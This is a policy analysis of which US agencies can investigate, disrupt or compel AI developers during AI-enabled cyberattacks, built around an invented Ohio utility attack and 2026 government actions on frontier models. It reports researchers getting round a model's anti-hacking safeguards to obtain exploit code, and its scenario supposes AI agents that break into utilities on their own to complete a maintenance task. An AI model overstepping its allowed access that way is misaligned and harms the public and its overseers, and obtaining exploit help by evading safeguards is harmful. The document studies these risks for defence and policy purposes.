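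The main drawback of relying on the Guard is that it could be stretched thin in a large attack. Many Guard cyber specialists work in computer security as civilians, so calling them up can take defenders away from other organisations under attack. States can lend each other teams after a local attack, but governors would be reluctant to lend theirs if AI agents were attacking every state at once. Rudd's statement raises the possibility of a joint cyber reserve, or of special funding for using Guard and reserve members. Either could make it easier for Cyber Command to use their skills, but might leave fewer people for governors to call on.

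### An attacker abroad using a model on American servers

Suppose a foreign intelligence officer working abroad opens an account with an American model developer under a false name and tells the model to break into American water companies. The model's agents run in a data centre in Virginia and send some of their traffic through a rented server in Germany. Different bodies could act against each part of the attack.

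| Part of the attack | Who may collect evidence | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's computer abroad | The NSA, under Executive Order 12333 | Cyber Command, with approval |
| The account and instructions held by the developer | The FBI, with a warrant or FISA order; the NSA, under Section 702 while the certification lasts | The developer, by suspending the account |
| The agents in Virginia | The developer; the FBI, with a court order or consent | The developer or data centre; the FBI, with a court's permission |
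| The relay server in Germany | German authorities; the NSA, subject to its own rules | German authorities; possibly Cyber Command, after high-level approval |
| The water companies' networks | The companies; the FBI and CISA, with consent | The companies, with help from CISA and, on request, the military |

The developer can act fastest, and suspending the account requires no military power. Cyber Command could damage the officer's computer, but agents already running in Virginia might carry on. The command could not use the 2018 or 2022 provisions against those agents, because both are limited to "foreign cyberspace", a phrase Congress did not define. A lawyer could argue that an American server under a foreign officer's control counts as foreign, but the argument is weak when the machine belongs to an American company and serves other customers. 10 U.S.C. 394 has no such limit, but it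 requires proper authorisation and does not remove the owner's constitutional rights.

The NSA can use Section 702 to collect the officer's instructions, because they travel from abroad to Virginia. The agents may then work for hours without further instructions and send thousands of messages from Virginia to a water company in Ohio. Those messages have a foreign end if the officer counts as the sender, but if the server does, they are wholly domestic and the NSA may not deliberately collect them. Congress wrote the rule with people's messages in mind and did not make clear which reading applies. A cautious NSA would probably collect the instructions and leave the agents' messages to the FBI and the developer.

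The response also depends on who the attacker is. The August programme might deal with a criminal abroad who has no link to a state, since the NSA has less reason to collect intelligence on such a person. If the account appeared to belong to an American, the NSA could not target it under Section 702, and the FBI would have to investigate first.

### The dual hat

The dual hat, under which General Rudd heads both bodies, dates from the creation of Cyber Command in 2010.

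Congress set conditions for ending the arrangement in 2016 and tightened them in 2019. The Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, must certify that a split would not create an unacceptable risk to Cyber Command's effectiveness. They must also find that:

- each body has the technical infrastructure it needs;
- both have command systems that keep military and intelligence operations from interfering with each other;
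- Cyber Command has adequate tools and weapons and can obtain more;
- it can collect intelligence and prepare for operations;
- it can train its staff, test its tools and rehearse its missions;
- its main cyber force is fully operational and has shown that it can do its job.

Supporters of the dual hat value the quick decisions it allows. Suppose the NSA is secretly monitoring a server from which foreign officers direct AI agents. Cyber Command may want to shut the server down, while the NSA may want to keep watching it to find other victims. One officer leading both organizations can weigh these aims and decide "at the speed of war", in Rudd's words. Two separate chiefs might have to take the dispute to the Secretary of Defense or the White House. A 2022 review by a group of senior advisers found that the arrangement had substantial benefits.

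Critics think the two jobs are too much for one person, and worry that a single officer may regularly favour military operations over intelligence, or the reverse, without outsiders hearing the case for the other. In 2016, President Obama supported splitting the roles once Cyber Command could function on its own. Officials in the first Trump administration pressed for a split in December 2020, but neither attempt succeeded.

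AI adds another reason for concern, because the officer whom Executive Order 14409 makes responsible for deciding which models have dangerous cyber capabilities also commands forces that want to use such capabilities. Rudd says Cyber Command is already using AI to detect, exploit and move through networks. Sutton (2026), in Pentagon testimony to the House that April, called for adopting frontier AI "at speed" while also protecting the models from attack. A developer that shares a model's weaknesses so that officials can protect the public may reasonably ask whether Cyber Command will also study them for its own operations. Giving the NSA and Cyber Command separate leaders would not prevent this, because the two would still share information, but the developer would deal with an official who had no cyber forces to equip.

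### Plans for a larger role at home

The administration's March 2026 cyber strategy raised expectations of the military. *Trump's Cyber Strategy* (Fattahi, 2026) describes it as a seven-page document with six policy pillars and a decisive turn towards offensive operations. The strategy appeared while CISA was losing staff, and Fattahi thinks its central problem is the gap between its ambitions and the government's capacity to carry them out. Rudd welcomed the "additional operational latitude" it gives cyber forces. Officials can approve different operations under a new strategy, but only within Cyber Command's existing legal authority.

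Rudd reported that Cyber Command's forces met their readiness standards but were too small for the threat. They had carried out more than two dozen "hunt forward" missions in 2025, searching partner countries' networks for intruders. An AI task force within the unit that defends the country from foreign hackers was running a growing number of pilot projects. More than 100 companies exchanged threat information with the command through a voluntary programme called UNDERADVISEMENT, but none of these activities gives the command a right to inspect a company's systems.

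Defending critical infrastructure is one of Cyber Command's official missions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, but the command pursues it largely overseas. Air University's *Operational Preparation of the Homeland* calls this approach necessary but insufficient, because stopping attackers abroad does not strengthen American networks that they have already entered. For example, Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon have hidden in American infrastructure, and officials believe they are preparing to disrupt it in a conflict over Taiwan.

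Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky (2026), in *Operationalizing a Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States*, propose letting Cyber Command hunt for intruders inside the United States in wartime. They would limit the hunting to the industrial control systems of the most important infrastructure, such as the equipment that runs power stations. National Guard units with relevant experience would start the work and coordinate with CISA and the Coast Guard. Kramer and his coauthors also want a council under the National Cyber Director to plan these campaigns with private security companies.

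The proposal's basic idea is sensible because few civilian responders know both hacking and industrial machinery. But its success would depend on preparation in peacetime. A military team that first saw a power station's controls during a war could do harm by mistake, and AI agents might complete an attack before the team had learned the system. Congress would also have to decide whether an owner could refuse entry and what counts as wartime, since states often carry out cyberattacks without declaring war. Because the proposal covers only industrial controls, the military teams could not search model developers' ordinary computer systems, even when an attacker was using one of their models.

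## A worked example from the first hour to the ninetieth day

Officials and companies have rehearsed parts of an AI emergency. CISA practised exchanging information with industry, and RAND, a research organisation, explored what the president's senior advisers would want to do. No public exercise appears to have followed a single attack over weeks and included the victims, the agencies and the model developer.

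### CISA's exercises and the playbook

On 13 June 2024, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry, held the first federal exercise to simulate an incident involving an AI-enabled system. More than 50 AI experts attended the four-hour exercise at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. According to CyberScoop (2024), participants included the FBI, the NSA, the Defense Department, ODNI and Cyber Command's Cyber National Mission Force, along with Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM, Palantir, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks.

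Participants quoted in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) thought an attack on an AI-enabled system would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack. Lucas, in *Thoughts*, a participant's notes on the day, was less sure, and saw AI as one more technique that each industry's existing procedures could probably absorb, even if it made attacks faster. The harder problem was that companies might think it too risky to share information even when they had a way to do it. A company could be sharing with its customers, competitors and suppliers, and it might view the Justice Department differently from the Defense Department. A model developer whose paying customer turns out to be the attacker would have all these worries.

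The second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure organisations adding AI to their operations, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA published the finished version, the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, in January 2025. It covers what companies should include when they report an AI-related incident or flaw, what CISA will do with the information, and which legal protections apply. Sharing is voluntary, and many of the protections come from the 2015 information-sharing law.

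The playbook mainly covers incidents that endanger an AI system or the systems connected to it. If a gang rents a working model and uses it to attack a water company, the model itself is not in danger, so the playbook applies only loosely to an AI-enabled cyberattack.

Civilian federal agencies have one playbook for responding to incidents and another for responding to vulnerabilities. CISA wrote both after a May 2021 executive order, as ITPro's *CISA unveils government cyber security response playbooks* describes. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called for revising them to cover AI systems and to require agencies' security chiefs to consult their chief AI officers. No revised version appears to be public, so it is unclear whether CISA made the changes.

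### RAND's crisis exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario exercise run four times over two months from spring 2025. About 50 people took part, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. In each two-hour session, they played the National Security Council's Principals Committee. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water controls had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

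The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists or a rogue AI agent were responsible, they wanted China's help. They could not easily prepare for both, so many asked for a faster way to attribute attacks. They also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

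The emphasis on attribution partly reflects the exercise's design, since the first half withheld the culprit's identity and asked players how to cope with that. The players' doubts about shutting systems down are more informative. In all four sessions, they thought the government would struggle to switch off dangerous equipment and would need help from the companies that made or ran it. They did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first and defaulted to Homeland Security's list of sectors.

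These four sessions belong to a larger series, which Girven counts as 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. RAND's European branch and its partners later held three exercises, each with 15 to 20 senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands or France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that without agreed thresholds, players spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis. Players also depended on whatever the model's developer chose to tell them. The developer had government backing, which might have made officials more reluctant to act against it than American officials would be.

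### The invented case

The companies and events in this case are invented. At 6 a.m. on Monday 4 January 2027, AI agents start to disrupt three regional power companies and five city-owned water utilities in Ohio and Pennsylvania. Nobody dies, but about 600,000 customers lose electricity in freezing weather, and two of the water utilities can no longer tell whether their treatment is working.

The agents run on the servers of an American model developer, which rents them to customers. The account belongs to a small engineering contractor in Ohio, whose contract bars the developer from storing its prompts. One of the power companies is publicly traded and on Homeland Security's list of infrastructure where an attack could be catastrophic. CIRCIA's rule is almost certainly not yet in force.

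**Hour 1 (Monday, 7 a.m.).** Operators at the power companies know that the power is out and that some of their screens are showing wrong information. The water utilities know only about their own faults, and the developer is not yet aware of any of the problems. A power company must alert the Energy Department within an hour if a cyber event has interrupted its operations, but the operators may still suspect a technical fault.

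Each utility runs its own response, while state emergency managers look after people without heat. No federal agency formally leads, because officials have not yet identified a cyber incident. Nobody knows yet that there is an attacker to act against or an AI developer to contact. If CISA and the Department of Energy have both heard about the outage, they may call the same control room with the same questions.

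**Hour 24: Tuesday, 6 a.m.** The power companies concluded at noon on Monday that someone had broken in, and called the FBI and CISA. The water utilities have only just reached the same conclusion. At 2 a.m. a security firm working for one of the power companies traced the activity to the developer's servers and phoned the developer. The developer's records show that the agents have reached 11 utilities, three of which have not noticed anything.

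The developer is now the only organisation that can see the whole attack. It may warn a private power company directly. But a city-owned water utility is a government body under the Stored Communications Act, so the developer needs an exception to give it the customer's records, as it does with CISA. The danger to people without heat or safe water should justify an emergency disclosure. Lawyers may be less willing to approve a warning to rival developers if Congress has let the 2015 information-sharing law lapse. In November, infrastructure associations asked for a ten-year renewal (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

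Under PPD-41, the FBI, CISA and ODNI become the lead agencies once officials judge the incident significant. They disagree almost at once. The FBI asks the developer to preserve its records and leave the account open for six hours so that investigators can see who logs in, but CISA and Energy want it closed immediately. The water utilities want an hour's notice so they can switch to manual operation.

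None of them can order the developer to comply. The FBI could seek a court's permission to disable the agents, but the developer can act sooner. The developer gives the utilities the hour they asked for and closes the account at 5 a.m. The FBI loses its chance to watch the account, but the decision probably spares some customers another day without power.

The NSA cannot target the account because it appears to belong to an American company, and Cyber Command has no foreign target. The governors can send National Guard teams to any utility that will let them in.

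**Hour 72: Thursday, 6 a.m.** Power is back almost everywhere. CISA has warned the three utilities that had noticed nothing. On Tuesday evening the president declared a grid security emergency, and the Energy Department used it to issue the power companies orders that can last 15 days.

A Cyber UCG formed on Wednesday because one of the victims was on Homeland Security's list. It formed faster than the groups for SolarWinds and Exchange, but by then most customers had their power back. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency represented their sectors in the group, and the NSA supported it.

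An FBI warrant has produced payment details and login times but no prompts. The last login came from the contractor's office on 18 December. The contractor's owner, who thinks someone stole the login credentials, lets the FBI copy the office computers.

The FBI now wants the utilities to leave the affected machines untouched, while the Department of Energy wants them rebuilt before the next cold night. The department can issue emergency orders, but the FBI needs consent or a warrant, so the utilities will probably rebuild first unless investigators can copy the machines quickly.

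They also disagree about publicity. CISA wants to publish technical details, but the FBI fears that this would alert the attacker. Even if CISA publishes nothing, the power company must disclose the attack by Monday 11 January unless the Attorney General approves a delay, because the company is publicly traded and decided on Tuesday that the attack was important to investors.

### The reporting clocks, with and without CIRCIA

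For now, only federal civilian agencies must generally report incidents to CISA, but the larger power companies must too. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* explains that a grid reliability standard, CIP-008-6, requires them to report to CISA and to their industry's warning centre. They can use the same form they send to the Department of Energy. The table shows which reports each organisation would have to make in the invented case.

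| Organisation | Without CIRCIA's rule | With the rule in force |
|---|---|---|
| Power companies | Energy, within an hour of a cyber event that interrupts operations; larger companies also report to CISA under the grid standard | The same, plus a report to CISA by noon on Thursday (hour 78), unless an earlier report counts |
| Water utilities that had realised they were under attack | No general federal duty to report a cyberattack; customers must hear within 24 hours of a treatment failure that could endanger health | The same, plus a report to CISA by 6 a.m. on Friday (hour 96), if they serve more than 3,300 people |
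| Energy Department | Must notify other agencies "rapidly" under PPD-41 | Must also pass each report to CISA within 24 hours |
| Publicly traded power company | Investors, within four business days of finding the attack important to them | The same |
| Model developer | Nothing to federal agencies; state duties probably do not apply | The same |
| Contractor | Nothing | Probably nothing, because it is too small |

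If the rule were in force, no victim would owe CISA a CIRCIA report by hour 72, because the 72-hour deadline starts when a victim concludes that someone has broken in, and even the power companies took six hours to do that. The rule would help sooner by requiring Energy to pass on the first reports it received by Tuesday. It would matter more if a water utility did not want to report a break-in.

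Power companies' existing reporting duties may also produce less information than expected. According to Ampyx Cyber, companies filed 16 reports in the first four years of CIP-008-6, and none described an incident that met the standard's full definition of reportable. Without the rule, CISA would depend on voluntary reports from water utilities. Mascellino notes that an existing federal programme can protect such reports from public disclosure.

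### Day 10: three possible answers

On Thursday 14 January, FBI examiners finish analyzing the contractor's computers. Their findings greatly affect the action against the attacker but barely change CISA's work for the utilities, which need the same repairs whoever was responsible.

**A foreign state.** The examiners find malicious software that the NSA has seen a foreign intelligence service use. The NSA can now collect intelligence on the service's officers abroad, and Cyber Command can ask for approval to disable their servers. The NSA may want to keep watching for other victims, while CISA wants to warn those victims before the service reaches them. The FBI still leads threat response, but if the president is considering retaliation, the most important decisions move to the National Security Council, where RAND's players found it hard to combine their choices.

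**A criminal group.** A ransom demand arrives with details that only the intruder could know, and the FBI traces it to a gang abroad. Federal prosecutors take a larger role, and foreign police may make arrests. Officials could also use the August 2026 programme to disrupt the gang with a private company's help, though the disruption might warn the suspects before anyone can arrest them.

In either case, the attacker could open an account with another developer. In *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*, Cilluffo and Sellers (2026) want developers to warn one another so that someone barred from one service cannot move unnoticed to the next. Such warnings would be useless against an attacker running a downloaded model. Officials in the European exercises lost much of their leverage when the second half introduced a downloadable model.

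**Agents acting without instruction.** The examiners find no intruder. On 18 December an engineer at the contractor told the agents to keep checking on customers' equipment over the holidays, and the agents broke into the utilities to carry out that task. Closing one account no longer looks like enough, because the same model may be doing similar work for thousands of other customers.

Officials would want the developer to restrict the model, but neither the FBI nor CISA can order that. Cilluffo and Sellers argue that designated authorities should be able to require limits or a temporary suspension when developers cannot adequately control a model's risks. Without that power, officials would have to ask, and the developer would have to weigh an unexplained failure against cutting off customers who have done nothing wrong.

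| What changes | Foreign state | Criminal group | Agents acting without instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat response | FBI, with national security lawyers and more help from the NSA | FBI, with federal prosecutors and perhaps the Secret Service | FBI, mainly to establish how it happened and whether anyone committed a crime |
| Action against the attacker | Cyber Command abroad, with approval | Arrests, or disruption under the August programme | No attacker; the developer and contractor must stop the agents |
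| Main sources of new evidence | NSA collection abroad and FISA orders | Criminal warrants and foreign police | Consent and subpoenas |
| Pressure on the developer | Requests; Treasury sanctions could bar it from serving named people | The same | Requests to restrict the model for everyone |
| Energy's emergency orders | Stand | Stand | Lose their clearest legal basis, since nobody acted maliciously |
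| Extra reports | None | CISA, within 24 hours of a ransom payment, if CIRCIA's rule is in force | State officials, if the loss of control caused a death or injury |
| Likeliest dispute | NSA wants to keep watching; CISA wants to warn victims | Prosecutors want arrests; other officials want quick disruption | FBI wants evidence; CISA wants engineers to speak freely |

Energy's orders change at an awkward time, with six days left. If power companies still needed directions, the secretary would have to rely on the older authority over generators and networks.

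### Day 30: Wednesday 3 February

The FBI, CISA and the developer now know much more than the utilities, and Congress knows the least. The Energy Department's orders ended on 20 January unless the secretary renewed them. CISA's teams are still checking the 11 networks for anything the agents left behind. The Cyber UCG is probably still meeting if the attacker is a state, but its members may already have handed the remaining work to CISA if the agents acted without instruction.

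If CIRCIA's rule is in force, the victims still have to send CISA updates; otherwise, further reports to CISA are mostly voluntary. California's 15-day reporting deadline has passed, but the developer probably had nothing to report to the state because no one was killed or injured.

Action abroad against a state or gang may continue, subject to the same approvals as before. In the third case, the contractor and the developer are witnesses and possible suspects, so their lawyers now attend conversations that engineers had without them on the first night.

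Congress can ask the developer for its records, and a committee can subpoena them. The Justice Department may object that publishing them would harm its investigation. CISA wants to use some of the same material to advise other utilities. The Cyber UCG can help the agencies agree on what to release, but it cannot tell a congressional committee to wait.

### Day 90: Sunday 4 April

The utilities have long been back to normal, the Cyber UCG has probably dissolved, and officials are reviewing what went wrong. If the Homeland Security secretary declared a significant incident in the first week, CISA's special coordinating role lasts until early May. The FBI keeps the criminal case, and ODNI and the NSA keep watching if a foreign state was involved.

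The surveillance court's certification for Section 702 ended on 17 March, so, unless Congress has acted, collecting a foreign suspect's messages through American companies is now slower. CIRCIA's rule may have taken effect by April, but it probably would not require victims to report an attack they discovered in January.

If the FBI has identified suspects, prosecutors may want to reveal enough evidence to charge them, while the NSA may want to protect the sources that identified them. In the third case, the dispute is more likely to be between CISA, which wants to publish what the AI agents did, and prosecutors who are still considering charges against the contractor or the developer.

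The developer can reopen the contractor's account or keep it closed, as its contract allows. The FBI's request to preserve the account records, sent on the first night, expires on Monday 5 April. Unless investigators renew it by then, the developer may delete any records they have not served a demand for.

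## The access to AI models that the NSA and other agencies already have

In the invented case, neither the FBI nor CISA could order the developer to close an account or restrict its model. Yet by December 2026, without any major attack, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, persuaded OpenAI to delay a full release, and reportedly persuaded Anthropic, OpenAI, and Google to pause some research. An executive order makes the NSA responsible for deciding which models have dangerous hacking abilities. Other departments hold most of the legal powers to compel a company, and officials used one of the Commerce Department's powers against Anthropic's models.

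### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3, printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers to show new models to the government.

Officials use the test, which the order calls a "benchmarking process", to set a threshold of ability. The NSA's director then decides which models reach that threshold, making them "covered frontier models". The director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Defense Department officials, but none of them can veto the decision. The Commerce secretary, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role in setting up the process.

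Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help officials choose those partners. The government must protect the developer's trade secrets and guard against leaks by its own staff.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, as J. Benton Heath points out in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*. Press reports often described the period as a review before public release. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves. Heath concludes that the government and a few companies could keep a powerful model from the public indefinitely. The developer would have to agree, and a company that has spent billions on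 a model usually wants to sell it widely.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. Heath argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed one through this order anyway, because the order relies on no specific statute. The order also gives companies no right to sue over how officials apply it.

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that a developer can decline the programme but "can't decline the label", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. That is true of a model already on sale, which the NSA can test like any other customer, but the NSA can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it. The label itself imposes no duty, but the law firm Ropes & Gray expects companies that stay out to face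 informal pressure as rivals join. The firm also notes that developers may not know in advance which models will qualify, because the criteria are secret.

Trump had refused to sign an earlier version in May, hours before a planned ceremony, saying he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. That draft gave the government 90 days with a model. David Sacks, an investor and adviser who reportedly led the opposition to it, called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases. Little else of substance appears to have changed, so the NSA kept its central role.

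### Gold Eagle

The order also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. AI models can find flaws faster than programmers can fix them, and several companies scanning the same program may send its maintainers the same report. The clearinghouse is supposed to prevent duplicate scans, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which need fixing first and help distribute the fixes.

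Gold Eagle opened on 14 July, according to the law firm Steptoe. The Treasury oversees it in partnership with CISA and the Defense Department and must consult the NSA's director and the National Cyber Director, ClearanceJobs (2026) reports. The White House (2026) said in its announcement that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in reports of flaws and relied on agencies' existing powers and funding.

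Companies had little guidance at first. In late July, K&L Gates (2026), another law firm, found none on how to join, how officials would set priorities, or what would protect the information companies submitted. Ropes & Gray warned that a court could later order a participant to hand over the same information. The 2015 information-sharing law may offer some protection while it remains in force.

Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws, so a developer can contribute what its model finds without letting officials test the model. The reports could still be valuable to the NSA, because an unfixed flaw is a way into an adversary's computers. Under a policy published in 2017, officials weigh whether to disclose a newly discovered flaw or keep it for intelligence work, and the NSA provides the secretariat for those decisions. The White House did not explain in its announcement whether agencies may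 exploit a flaw submitted to Gold Eagle before the vendor fixes it.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

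On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security told Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either version. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, because export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as a "deemed export". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone.

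Officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic argues that this was routine defensive work. When it gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including much weaker ones, all succeeded. The company still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests from programmers.

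On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable became publicly available again the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the terms in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on procedures for these and future models. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

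Anthropic also promised to give designated government partners early access to any model that greatly advances abilities relevant to national security, access to the model's safeguards, and staff to help with testing. This goes further than the order, because Anthropic has just seen what action Commerce can take. Bove, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

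The NSA does not appear to have controlled these events. Commerce acted seven weeks before the classified test was due, and parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

A request from officials was enough to make OpenAI limit its release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June the company released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned to open the model to everyone that day and called the change "bad news". According to RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, cites an Axios report of 8 July that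 the administration had approved a broad launch. Public accounts do not identify which agency made the request or gave the approval.

OpenAI might have agreed without the example of Anthropic's withdrawal two weeks earlier, but a company preparing a launch would have found that example hard to ignore. The delay lasted less than two weeks.

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued in September to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether a developer that joined could also share its models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The administration does not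 appear to have published the text since.

In August the White House told major developers that the testing programme would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This leaves out advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The NSA can still download and test those models, but not before their public release, and no American official can recall them.

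### What the NSA says it wants

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an industry conference in August, "We want access to all the models." He did not name the companies involved or say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model. Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a model on the company's servers, running a copy on a government network, or testing it for security. The first gives the NSA little more than any large customer gets. A copy on a government network would let the NSA use the model without the developer seeing its prompts.

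The NSA wants to use these models as well as test them. A separate national security directive in June told defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay, and to buy from several companies to avoid depending on one. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the NSA was already experimenting with Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

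According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), by December the NSA was also reviewing unreleased models more closely than the public knew and sometimes slowing them down. VandeHei writes that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" but names none of them. Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6 may be most of these, or there may have been other cases that neither the companies nor the government disclosed.

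### The pause in cryptography research

The NSA's influence is clearest in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on problems that might help break encryption. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal it.

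The request became public in early December, but unnamed sources told Reuters that Anthropic had been holding off since October and that Google's cryptography research had almost stopped in November. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, adds that OpenAI had paused too. VandeHei found it unclear whether all three companies had complied.

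On 2 December the NSA and American technology companies announced that some widely used cryptography was weaker than experts had believed. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had reported them promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

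The statement did not mention a pause, but it reads like a polite objection to a long one. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on common encryption. But they defended testing models' cryptographic abilities before release, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

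The NSA has since proposed going further, according to Reuters' sources. It is considering security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, limits on what commercial users can do with the models, and a first look for itself at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

Altman supported government control in this area, calling it a special case because the government has a strong interest in encryption. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies will do the research that Americans cannot: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when Chinese models were, by some estimates, only 90 days behind American ones.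 Clearances would also cause trouble for the companies' many foreign researchers, some of whom could lose access to their own work.

The proposals have a weak legal basis if companies refuse. Under the president's general classification rules, officials can classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it, which would not normally include a theorem proved by a private company's model. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which Congress made secret by statute wherever it originates. Any ban on publishing mathematics would also face a First Amendment challenge. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the amendment covers computer source code. The NSA therefore depends heavily on the companies' consent, or on another department's willingness to threaten them.

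### Who can compel a developer

Officials have three main ways to put legal pressure on a developer that refuses. The NSA can supply intelligence to support each one, but other officials decide whether to apply that pressure.

| Power | Who holds it | What it can do to a developer | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce, through the Bureau of Industry and Security | Require a licence before foreigners can have a model | Aimed at foreigners; little use once anyone can download the model |
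| Procurement and supply-chain designations | The Defense secretary for military contracts; Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence for civilian and intelligence agencies | Exclude a company's products from government work | The company can still sell to everyone else |
| Defense Production Act | The president, who has delegated much of it to department heads | Require a company to put government contracts first, or to provide information | Designed to increase production; lapses unless Congress renews it |

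Export controls worked quickly in June because Commerce can impose them on a single company by letter. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from the usual rule-making procedure and from most court review. Anthropic could not verify every customer's nationality, but a developer that could might have kept serving American users, including any criminals among them.

Commerce's legal theory is also questionable. The department had long advised that a foreigner who uses software over the internet without downloading it has generally not received an export. Anthropic might have had a case, but it negotiated instead, so no court ruled on the point. The theory matters less for open-weight models. A developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, as Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

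In February 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States and for weapons that kill without human control. The label is meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), a federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of power. The judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action, but the dispute was still going on in August. The NSA had obtained exceptions that let it keep working with Anthropic, which suggests that the intelligence value of a good model can outweigh the Pentagon's dispute with its maker.

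**The Defense Production Act** of 1950 gives the president power to gather information from companies, which President Biden used in a 2023 executive order to make developers report on their most powerful AI models. That requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Pentagon reportedly threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026. A president could probably use it to demand computing time or priority service for defenders during an attack. It is much less suited to delaying a model's release, because Congress wrote it to make companies supply things.

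A developer therefore has reason to listen when the NSA asks for something, even though the agency cannot order it to act.

### The civilian testing centre

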